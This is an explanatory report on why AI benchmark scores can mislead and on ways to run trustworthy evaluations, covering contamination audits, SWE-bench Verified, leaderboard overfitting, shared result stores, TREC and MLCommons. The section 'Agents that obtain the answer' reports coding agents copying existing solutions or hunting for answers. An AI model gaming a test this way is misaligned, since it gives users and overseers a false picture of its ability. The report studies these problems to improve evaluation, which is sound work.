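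An audit takes 3,200 requests if it predicts 16 words or word fragments from each of 100 documents, twice each. On 11 open models with known training data, the method gave a dataset the model had trained on a higher score than one it had not in about 95% of pairs. But the unseen texts were all newer than the models, so differences in date or subject may explain part of this result. Lau and colleagues call their audits of commercial models mainly exploratory.

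Researchers can also write a fresh test as similar as possible to the old one and compare scores. For example, *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) rebuilt one category of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and compared 20 models' scores on the two versions. This measures the effect on scores directly, but a gap may also mean that the new questions are harder.

If an audit finds nothing, the test may be clean or the audit may be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of questions an audit needs:

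*m* ≈ (2.486 / (α*e*))²

Here α is the share of questions that leaked, and *e* is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. The constant gives the audit an 80% chance of finding a leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *e* is 0.5 and a tenth of the questions leaked, the audit needs about 2,500 questions. With 500 questions, it could reliably detect a leak only if at least 22% of them had leaked. These figures are approximate, because the formula proved unreliable for small audits. Shihab and colleagues also cite tests by Zarzecki and colleagues on 25 models, in which only 201 of 335 audits gave the right result.

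### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to fix the code. The project's own tests, which the model doesn't see, grade the fix. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

OpenAI suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Working with the benchmark's creators, it had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. On 13 August 2024 OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, along with all the reviewers' labels. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. OpenAI already warned in its announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), that models trained on internet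 text had probably seen the material.

Developers began to routinely report scores on the test when they announced new models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

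The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the bug report, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate of faults across the whole benchmark is lower. Still, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record.

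GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, but the model's reasoning mentioned the option and roughly when the project had added it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months. Leaked knowledge could easily have been enough to produce that gain, though this doesn't prove that it did.

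OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. But OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the audit can't show how much contamination raised any score.

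In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI competes with the developers of the other two models, but its account is more credible because it also found contamination in its own model. The test is still in use. Epoch AI continues to list it, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

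OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice five months later. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

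Both sides of the debate can cite this history. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified leaked because they were public, but OpenAI could audit 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which it had not created, because they were public too. Hiding the files of SWE-bench Verified would have done little to protect it, because the fixes were on the web before anyone made the benchmark, so a secret test would have needed new problems.

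### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a simple rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with:

- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
- which unstated details the scoring requires, such as the name of a function
- what the organisers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
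- a second score on any cleaner part of the test

The second score can change which model leads. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 20 of the 82 faulty ones, and model B solves 395, including five of the faulty ones. A leads by 80% to 79% on all 500 tasks, but B leads by 93.3% to 90.9% on the other 418. Outsiders can't do this calculation for real models because OpenAI published the results of its 2026 audit but not the labels for each task, as Ganhotra complains.

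*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) shows what an outsider can contribute. Ding built a program that looks for names and other details that a coding test requires but its description omits. In SWE-Milestone, 25 of 98 graded tasks depended on an unstated name or file path that an agent couldn't work out. Parts of the code with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed the scores but mostly preserved the ranking. Ding released the program and the corrected test lists so others can check and reuse the work.

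Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal tests. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, but didn't describe what was in the test. A company could publish most of an audit trail without revealing the questions, though readers would still have to trust the company. Audits also take a lot of work. OpenAI's 2026 audit took at least 828 individual reviews to cover little more than a quarter of the benchmark.

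### Repeated submission and the Ladder

Even if nobody sees the hidden answers, each score reveals a little about them. Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 400 sets of random answers. By luck, about half of the sets score above 50%. If they keep only those sets and choose the most common answer to each question, the result will score about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best single set. The combined answers would still get only 50% of new questions right.

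*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this attack to show how a leaderboard can go wrong. Honest developers cause a milder form of the problem when they keep every change that raised their score and drop every change that lowered it, because some of those rises were luck. Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests, therefore shows scores on one part of the hidden data during a contest and uses the rest for the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but not the scores shown during the contest.

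Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, gives entrants less information. If a new submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of 1 point, an entrant would see:

| Submission | Real score on the hidden test | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
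| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 72% |

The entrant can't tell that submission 2 did better than submission 3, so they can't use small accidental gains to guide the next attempt. For real contests, Blum and Hardt suggest setting the margin to the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. On 1,000 questions, a system that fixes 40 old mistakes and makes 25 new ones gains 1.5 points. That is more than the standard error of about √65 / 1,000, or 0.8 points, so the new score appears. If the system fixed 35 and made 30 new ones, the half-point gain would stay hidden.

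On a leaderboard that reports every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times as large with 10,000 submissions as with 100. Under the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on the error rises by only about a quarter over the same range. Blum and Hardt applied the rule to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows only that the rule did no harm.

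The Ladder is weaker if one entrant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that enters 27 variants of a model, as one did on Arena, would pose the same problem if the operator treated each variant as a separate entrant. The Ladder also can't limit what developers learn from a public test, which they can run themselves as often as they like. Statistical corrections can lower an inflated top score, but in simulations from *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), two models with true success rates of 50% and 50.5% were still hard to rank on 500 tasks.

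### ImageNet's second test set

Researchers had tuned image classifiers against ImageNet's public test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much damage this had done. They repeated the original procedure to build a new set of 10,000 images, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying online workers to confirm what each one showed.

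Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, close behind the new leader. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. The new scores closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the old images thus corresponded to a gain of about 11 points on the new ones. If later models had improved mostly by fitting the old test, their advantage would have shrunk on the new one.

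Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the images that the most workers had agreed on, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a bias in how the study had matched new images to old ones. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting may explain some of the rest, particularly if it affected all the models about equally, which the straight line doesn't rule out.

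Blum and Hardt had offered a possible reason for such results. If researchers use a test only to check whether their latest system clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it.

The ImageNet result only partly applies to language models, because they may have trained on the test answers, while the ImageNet classifiers had not. The closest equivalent for language models is GSM1k, a version of the school maths test GSM8K with new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Accuracy also tended to fall further for models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions. The best models' GSM8K scores were therefore roughly right, but a buyer using the test to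 compare weaker models could have picked the wrong one.

Even without seeing a test's questions, models can differ in how much they have practised for it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Rankings that had contradicted one another then agreed much better. This method compares how well models can perform after equal preparation, which is useful to someone who plans to train one further, but someone choosing a finished assistant needs to know how it performs as sold.

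### Agents that obtain the answer

An agent with tools can cheat on a test even if its training data didn't contain the answers. Researchers have caught agents copying existing answers instead of working them out, or passing the automatic scoring without doing the task. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

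Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models new problems with no answers available. Nearly every model still tried to find one, mostly on the hardest problems, though some tried much more often than others. Gui thinks models learn this habit in training environments where they can find the answer.

Even if the questions are secret, operators have to keep the answers and the scorer out of the agent's reach, and to read records of what agents did as well as their scores. They also need clear rules about what agents may use, because a programmer who found an official fix for a bug would normally be right to use it. If the rules forbid this, operators could publish each agent's score alongside the number of times it broke the rules. A user would want to know that an assistant takes forbidden shortcuts, even if none worked during the test.

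### Mixed designs and how to choose between them

Most organisers don't have to choose between full openness and full secrecy. Four compromises address different parts of the problem:

| Design | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public practice set and hidden test | Developers can prepare without seeing the scored questions | Outsiders can't check the scored questions |
| Delayed release | Outsiders can eventually check everything | Buyers may already have relied on faulty scores |
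| Fresh questions | Older models can't have trained on them | New questions cost money and may differ in difficulty |
| Tester runs the model | Developers can't choose the set-up or report only good runs | Questions still reach the company unless it hands over the model |

TravelPlanner and GAIA combine public practice questions with a hidden test. SWE-bench Multimodal, a version with visual tasks, also keeps the grading of its test set private and scores entries through an online tool, according to OpenLM's *SWE-bench*. Combining public practice questions with a hidden test is probably the best starting point for a small group, because it costs little and lets developers find problems with the format early. The operator still has to limit submissions.

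*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a test with fresh questions in separate editions for 2025 and 2026. Some organisers go further and keep collecting questions that current models fail, while developers train on the earlier ones. But *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds of this.

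Testers can already run their own tests on most models. In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers ran the current generation of models with the same simple scaffold, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results that the companies had not reported themselves. To also keep the questions secret from a company, testers need a copy of its model on their own machines. This is easy with open-weight models, but other companies would have to trust the testers with their model weights, which are their most valuable property.

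The operator of a hidden test can also publish part of it so that outsiders can check the quality of the questions. An operator with 1,000 hidden questions, for example, could publish a random 100 and stop counting them toward scores. If outsiders found faults in ten, about 10% of the remaining questions would probably be faulty too, give or take nearly 6 percentage points.

Existing evidence can't show which design is best overall. The comparison by Akhtar and colleagues, for instance, included only four private benchmarks. Recht and colleagues describe a better study, in which a test's creators split it at random and keep one half hidden for several years, but they could find no suitable data. For language models, organisers could write 2,000 new questions, publish half and test each new model on both halves. If a model scored about 80%, a gap of more than about 3.5 points between the halves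 would be hard to put down to chance. Testing models that predate the questions' publication would show whether one half happened to be harder.

The organisers would also record the faults that outsiders reported in the public half. At the end, they would let outsiders check the secret half too, and count the faults that their own reviewers had missed. If leaks changed the models' ranking more than the undiscovered faults did, secrecy would be the better policy for that kind of test. If the faults changed it more, the organisers should publish the questions.

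## The case for an open commons run by researchers

Many researchers want to share the work of writing test questions, running models and recording scores, by contributing tests and results to shared stores in a common format. Their main argument is that a careful test result is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, and everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Economists call such a thing a public good. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to the shared software and data behind evaluation, and write that "no single entity has sufficient incentive to build it alone".

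Companies such as Arena have built some of it alone. But Arena sells its detailed analyses and releases only part of its data, so the argument still holds for results that anyone can reuse.

### BIG-bench and what became of it

The main precedent is BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game. In 2022, 444 authors from 132 institutions released it with 204 tasks, according to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022). They worked openly on GitHub, where contributors could submit a task as a list of inputs and correct outputs or as a Python program.

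*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes how anyone could submit a task, which reviewers then judged by ten criteria. A task had to make sense to people, be too hard for current models and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet", a phrase quoted in *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*. The organisers accepted small tasks so that specialists could contribute without organising a large labelling effort. The tasks were more varied than a single laboratory would probably have produced. One asked models to guess a film from a row of emojis. Another was about Hindu mythology, and the best model got about 76% of the questions right, compared with 61% for the average human rater and 100% for the best rater.

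Researchers soon used only a small part of BIG-Bench. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how a later team picked 23 tasks for BIG-Bench Hard. The team chose tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, and required each to have more than 100 examples and answers that software could easily check. These rules made the scores more reliable but excluded the small specialist tasks that the organisers had encouraged.

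BIG-Bench Hard was a standard test of reasoning until the latest models scored above 90% and developers stopped reporting it, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder replacement. The older test's answers were also too easy to guess. Eight of its 23 tasks had two possible answers and another five had at most five, so random guesses would average about 22% even if they were all wrong on the other ten tasks.

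The organisers had called BIG-bench a "living benchmark" and planned to keep reviewing new tasks. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in March 2025, the latest change was from July 2024 and 107 issues were open. Volunteers may have tired or seen little point in maintaining a test that had become too easy for models. BIG-bench is good evidence that a crowd can write a broad test, but it isn't good evidence that a crowd will maintain one.

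### One model, two scores

Researchers who share a test can still get different results from it. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored much lower there on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, investigated in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* and found three programs that scored the same questions in different ways.

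The original program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and counted the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM, a harness from Stanford, required the model to produce the correct letter, so it got no credit if it preferred some other word. The harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter and text. The prompts also differed slightly.

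| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Comparing full answers can change the result because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Ten words with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Five words at only 0.3 each give 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, so the shorter answer scores higher unless the program corrects for length.

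The choice of program even changed the ranking. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by more than 6 points in HELM but lost by 4 in the EleutherAI harness. GPT-NeoX did no better than guessing by two methods but clearly better by the third. Volunteers later changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original program, so scores from its old and new versions aren't comparable either. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that developers were still using non-standard prompts for their MMLU scores.

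### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

Every Eval Ever is an attempt to make such differences visible. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. The project has a common format for results and a public store that anyone can add to. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks:

1. The source of the result, including who ran the test and whether the contributor ran it or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard
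2. The model, and whether the tester used an online service or their own machines
3. The settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are
4. The scores, with what each one measures, whether higher is better, and any margin of error
5. The individual questions, with the model's answers and their scores (optional)

The first block also gives the tester's relation to the developer. "First party" means the tester developed the model, "third party" means the tester is independent, and "self" means the people submitting the record ran the test.

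For example, a record in EvalEval's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives Grok 2 a score of 3.8% on GAIA. It lists Arcadia Impact as a third party and version 0.3.87 of Inspect AI as the harness. The exact score is 1/26, and GAIA has 26 public questions at Level 3, its hardest level, so the score probably covers only those. But the record labels the benchmark only as "GAIA", so a reader could easily compare the score with one for all 165 public questions.

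In this format, the two LLaMA scores are separate, valid records with different harnesses listed. If someone submitted a third score without naming the harness, the store would accept it with a warning. But you can't tell from a harness's name how it scored the answers, and Hugging Face had to read the code to find out.

Few researchers would fill in these fields by hand, so the project supplies programs that convert the files HELM, Inspect AI and EleutherAI's harness already produce into the common format. Volunteers have added converters for leaderboards such as SWE-bench Verified. Another program checks that each submission has the required fields and files and that the entries are correctly formatted. It also warns of likely duplicates, but it would not detect an invented score in the correct format.

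The per-question files are the best way to catch bad data. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared the scores on each question with the official ones. On one test, the same instructions had selected different examples, so the results weren't comparable. On another, Pythia's official answers were all empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. An average score alone would have made Pythia look bad at the task, when something had gone wrong with the official run.

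### How large the store is

By 4 May 2026 the store had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. Akhtar and colleagues had already used some of its data in their study of saturation.

These figures make the store look more like a broad community effort than it is. About 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and another 12% came from Hugging Face. The number of models is probably too high, because the list of most-run models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the coalition's tool for reading the store and merging such names. It reports 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, though from only about half as many results.

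Many records also lack details that the format was designed to hold. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results were missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% were missing the temperature. The project accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most published results.

### Corrections and credit

Three groups look after Every Eval Ever. Contributors submit data and software, volunteer reviewers advise on their own fields, and core maintainers have the final say. Anyone who wants a major change to the format has to propose it publicly. The maintainers try to reach a consensus, and if they fail, the majority decides and the minority's objections go on record.

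Nobody may overwrite an accepted record, since other researchers may already have relied on it. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays in the store, linked to the new one. A retracted record also stays, with the reason for its retraction. If an agent's developers complained that a leaderboard had tested it with an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the score as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result, but they wouldn't rule on which score was right. These rules are sensible for a store that people cite, but they are untested, because nobody had disputed a contribution when the paper came out.

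Volunteers get credit in a public list, and those who contribute substantially to a release become co-authors of its paper. BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam attracted hundreds of people this way. Authorship rewards joining a project better than it rewards staying, because someone who spends a year fixing old records may not get a new paper out of it. Converters help more with upkeep because they reduce the work, though they need maintenance whenever a harness or leaderboard changes its files.

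### A company's platform and a region's tests

Volunteers also need models to test and computers to run them on. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026) describes a service that Google's Kaggle launched in January. Users write tasks, group them into a benchmark and run it on models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, free up to a quota. Kaggle produces a leaderboard and keeps the exact outputs so others can check them.

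This makes it much cheaper for a student or a small charity to build a test. But Google competes on these leaderboards while its subsidiary sets the quotas and decides which models are available. Test authors would depend less on Google if they also kept their tasks and results elsewhere. Hugging Face offers a similar service, Community Evals, in which a benchmark's page collects the scores that people add to model pages (InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026)). Contributors to Every Eval Ever can post their results there too, with a link back to the full record.

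*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez et al., 2026) proposes LatamBoard, a way for Latin America to write its own tests of AI systems. The paper points out that almost every AI system in use in the region comes from elsewhere, and that hardly anyone has tested these systems on local tasks. A model that learned about crop pests from European and North American photographs, for example, may give plausible but wrong answers about a Colombian coffee plant. LatamBoard would label each test by task, field and language, so "/extract/medical/es-CL" would be a test of extracting information from medical text in Chilean Spanish.

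Daniel and colleagues think the main obstacle is a shortage of people to write the benchmarks. A good medical benchmark needs a doctor who knows the right answers, an engineer to write the scoring, a statistician to choose representative cases and a developer to make it run reliably. Few people have all four skills, so doctors, whose judgement matters most, are shut out. They call this the "Access Problem" and have no solution yet. They also leave open who would maintain the benchmarks and who would pay for the computing.

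Daniel and colleagues are too optimistic about how long a test would last. Their slogan is "built once, measured forever", but Akhtar and colleagues found that many benchmarks were saturated within two years. Daniel and colleagues also want companies to tune their systems on the same public tests that governments would use to audit them, so each test would need a hidden part for the audits.

### Who sets the standard

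Opening a benchmark to everyone may not give everyone a say in it. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that prominent benchmarks concentrate power, even when the people involved mean well. They find in AI benchmarking four of the five forms of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Many researchers work to raise scores while rich companies gain most of the benefit (exploitation). Groups that lack large computers or work on less common languages get little recognition (marginalisation). Others can take part but can't change the rules (powerlessness). One group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everybody (cultural imperialism).

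The history of BIG-bench partly supports them. Anyone could submit a task, but a later team chose the 23 that most researchers used. Every Eval Ever is also concentrated. Five companies made 23 of its 24 most-tested AI systems, though that could simply be because those companies make the most widely used models. Branford and Kraft cite good evidence that several popular benchmarks contain too many questions about men and Western places, but they don't measure how far benchmarks have drawn research away from other subjects.

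Branford and Kraft welcome the EvalEval Coalition's work but warn against relying on technical fixes alone. They propose local evaluation, which people would repeat regularly for a particular use. Regulators would provide places where those affected could debate what counts as a good result.

Local tests make it harder to compare systems across countries, and every place would face the Access Problem. But places can share a format while asking different questions. A Chilean hospital could decide what a good summary of a patient's record contains and still report its harness and settings the same way as everyone else. However, the format favours established practice. The project adds a field only if an existing harness or published result uses it, so a community with a new idea of quality would have to put it under "additional details", where few people would look.

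### Missing scores and unverified ones

A shared store contains only the scores that people submit, so if a developer publishes only its best ones, readers can't tell from the store that the others exist. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. On 180 combinations that both developers and outside testers had reported, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' records included 16.6% of them on average.

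The project responds by labeling each source and showing readers which details are missing. This helps readers notice missing settings, but not tests that developers ran and didn't report. Developers would have to announce their tests before running them to make those omissions visible. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but no benchmark in the collection had one.

The project also expects a shared store to reveal errors. "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light," says Leshem Choshen, one of its leaders, in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. But most combinations have a score from only one party, so there is no second score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of these gaps may be due to chance or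 different settings, so they don't show that anyone cheated.

Every Eval Ever doesn't run the tests itself, so it can't confirm a score. Results can carry a "verified" mark, but according to EvalEval's *How to use Evaluation Cards*, an organisation gets one by submitting data through its own Hugging Face account, so the mark shows who submitted the score, not whether it is correct. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* also describes badges that separate verified results from community-provided ones. A buyer could easily assume that either label means more than it does.

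Random checks would be a better safeguard, and for simple tests they would be cheap. Batzner and colleagues' middle estimate for reproducing one result is $0.96, assuming 1,000 short questions and an AI judge, so rerunning 300 randomly chosen results would cost about $290. If all 300 matched, it would be unlikely that more than about 1% of such results were wrong. But nobody can repeat a test properly without knowing its settings, so the maintainers would first have to get contributors to report them. Tests of agents would cost far more to repeat, so the commons would need regular funding or help from an established organisation, such as the industry consortium MLCommons, to check those.

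## The case for a standing body that runs the tests

Every Eval Ever can store a score but can't confirm it, and BIG-bench had hundreds of authors but too few people to maintain it afterwards. Supporters of a standing body conclude that trustworthy tests need a permanent organisation with paid staff, custody of the questions and a duty to keep running the tests. Their best example is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which NIST has held every year since 1992 to compare search systems.

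### A year at TREC

In 1990, researchers had no good way to show that a search method would work at a realistic scale. The largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, as Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) explain in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. The search company DIALOG was reluctant to adopt newer statistical methods because nobody had tried them on large collections. In 1991 Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, finished a collection of about 750,000 documents for DARPA. She then persuaded the agency to share it and support a workshop where groups would compare their systems.

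Each TREC takes about a year:

1. In November and December, researchers propose tasks, which TREC calls tracks, and a committee from government, industry and academia chooses among them.
2. Around March, the organisers release the documents.
3. In May or June, they release the questions. Participants run their own systems and return the results by August.
4. Judges, most of whom work for NIST, assess the results, and the scores are final by September or October.
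5. In November, participants meet to discuss what worked and what failed.

Participants usually have six to eight weeks with the questions, which leaves little time to rebuild a system around them.

TREC's tasks have become more like what AI assistants do in recent years. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes the 2025 round, in which 73 groups from 23 countries took part in ten tracks. In several tracks, systems had to write an answer and cite the documents it came from. Another track tested conversational search, and another had systems find products for shoppers.

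### Judging a pool of results

Nobody could read 750,000 documents for every question. NIST therefore uses pooling, a method that the British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones proposed in the 1970s but couldn't get the money to carry out. The organisers combine the top results from many systems into a pool, and the judges read only the documents in it. If NIST took the top 100 documents from each of 40 sets of results, the judges would have at most 4,000 documents to read for that question, and far fewer if the systems had found many of the same ones. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

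This could be unfair to a system that didn't contribute to the pool. Suppose it returns ten documents. The judges have marked six as relevant and two as irrelevant, but they haven't seen the other two because no earlier system found them. The system's precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, would be 60%, although the true figure could be as high as 80%.

To show how much this matters, Soboroff and Awad cite a check by Zobel, who rescored each system without the relevant documents that only it had found, as if it had never taken part. In the 1996 collection, those documents raised a system's score by only 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most, so the early pools were fair. But in 2005 the pools were too shallow for the number of documents. One common type of document filled them, and systems that found other types scored too low. NIST has since tried several ways of choosing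 which documents to judge, but Soboroff and Awad warn that these can favour the systems that took part.

The judges are mostly retired intelligence analysts, whom NIST trains for each track. They don't always agree about what is relevant, or even with their own earlier decisions, but changing the judgments has little effect on which search methods score best. Their time is limited, so a deeper pool means fewer questions. Many TREC collections have had only about 50, which is enough to detect large differences between systems but not small, consistent improvements.

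Pooling would save less work in a test of assistants than in a test of search systems. Search systems often return the same documents, so one judgment can be used for many systems, including some that don't exist yet. Assistants write a new reply each time, and somebody has to judge every one. The organisers could store a list of facts that a good reply should contain, but the list would have the same gaps as any other rubric.

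### What TREC did for search

TREC reports that search systems became about twice as effective in its first six years. Rowe and colleagues cite a study that ran successive versions of systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. One system, SMART, improved by 20% to 25% a year. Because the collection stayed the same, easier questions can't explain these gains. But neither figure shows how fast search would have improved without TREC.

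NIST commissioned Rowe and colleagues, of the research institute RTI International, to estimate TREC's value. They asked researchers what TREC's resources had been worth to them, and concluded that each dollar spent on TREC had returned between $3.35 and $5.07. The lower figure counts only benefits to the people who answered the survey, and the higher one extends the estimate to similar organisations. Of the 93 US respondents, 91 had used TREC's collections, so the survey probably missed people who had found little use for them. Another estimate, that US internet users had saved up to 3.15 billion hours by 2009, depends on the respondents' guess that TREC was responsible for 32% of the improvement in web search.

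The cost is more certain than the benefit. TREC cost its sponsors about $29 million from 1991 to 2009, or roughly $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars. The benefit doesn't have to be very large to justify that.

TREC would still be a poor model for telling buyers which assistant to choose. Participants must sign an agreement that bans advertising based on their results, and TREC may exclude anyone who breaks it. A company may enter an experimental prototype instead of its product, or deliberately make one part of a system worse to study another. The ban helps research by making it easier for companies to discuss failures openly. A body that tested assistants for the public would need companies to enter the products they sell, and those companies would have more to lose from a bad result.

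### MLCommons and results that companies can advertise

The industry consortium MLCommons takes the opposite approach to advertising. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests that researchers from companies and universities started in 2018, and it has more than 125 members and affiliates, including chip makers, cloud companies and universities. Members' staff form working groups that choose the tasks and write the rules.

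MLPerf has separate tests for training models and for running them. The training score is the time a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. A typical score for running a model is the number of requests a system can handle per second while its answers stay nearly as accurate as those of a reference version. In the closed division, everyone uses an equivalent model, so differences in scores come from the hardware and software. The open division allows more changes.

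Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit their results, code and logs in rounds held several times a year. Before publication, they inspect one another's submissions and can object to anything that breaks the rules. Rivals are good inspectors because they know the likely tricks and gain from exposing them, but they are less likely to object to a rule that suits them all.

A company may advertise its MLPerf results, but it must identify the test, version and division, and label any result that hasn't gone through MLPerf's review as unverified. These rules would also be useful for assistant benchmarks, because developers sometimes describe the same test in different ways. However, the rules don't stop a company from entering only the tests it expects to do well on.

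MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots that it released in December 2024. A chatbot receives about 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Several AI judges assess the replies, and the chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Developers can prepare with a separate set of practice prompts.

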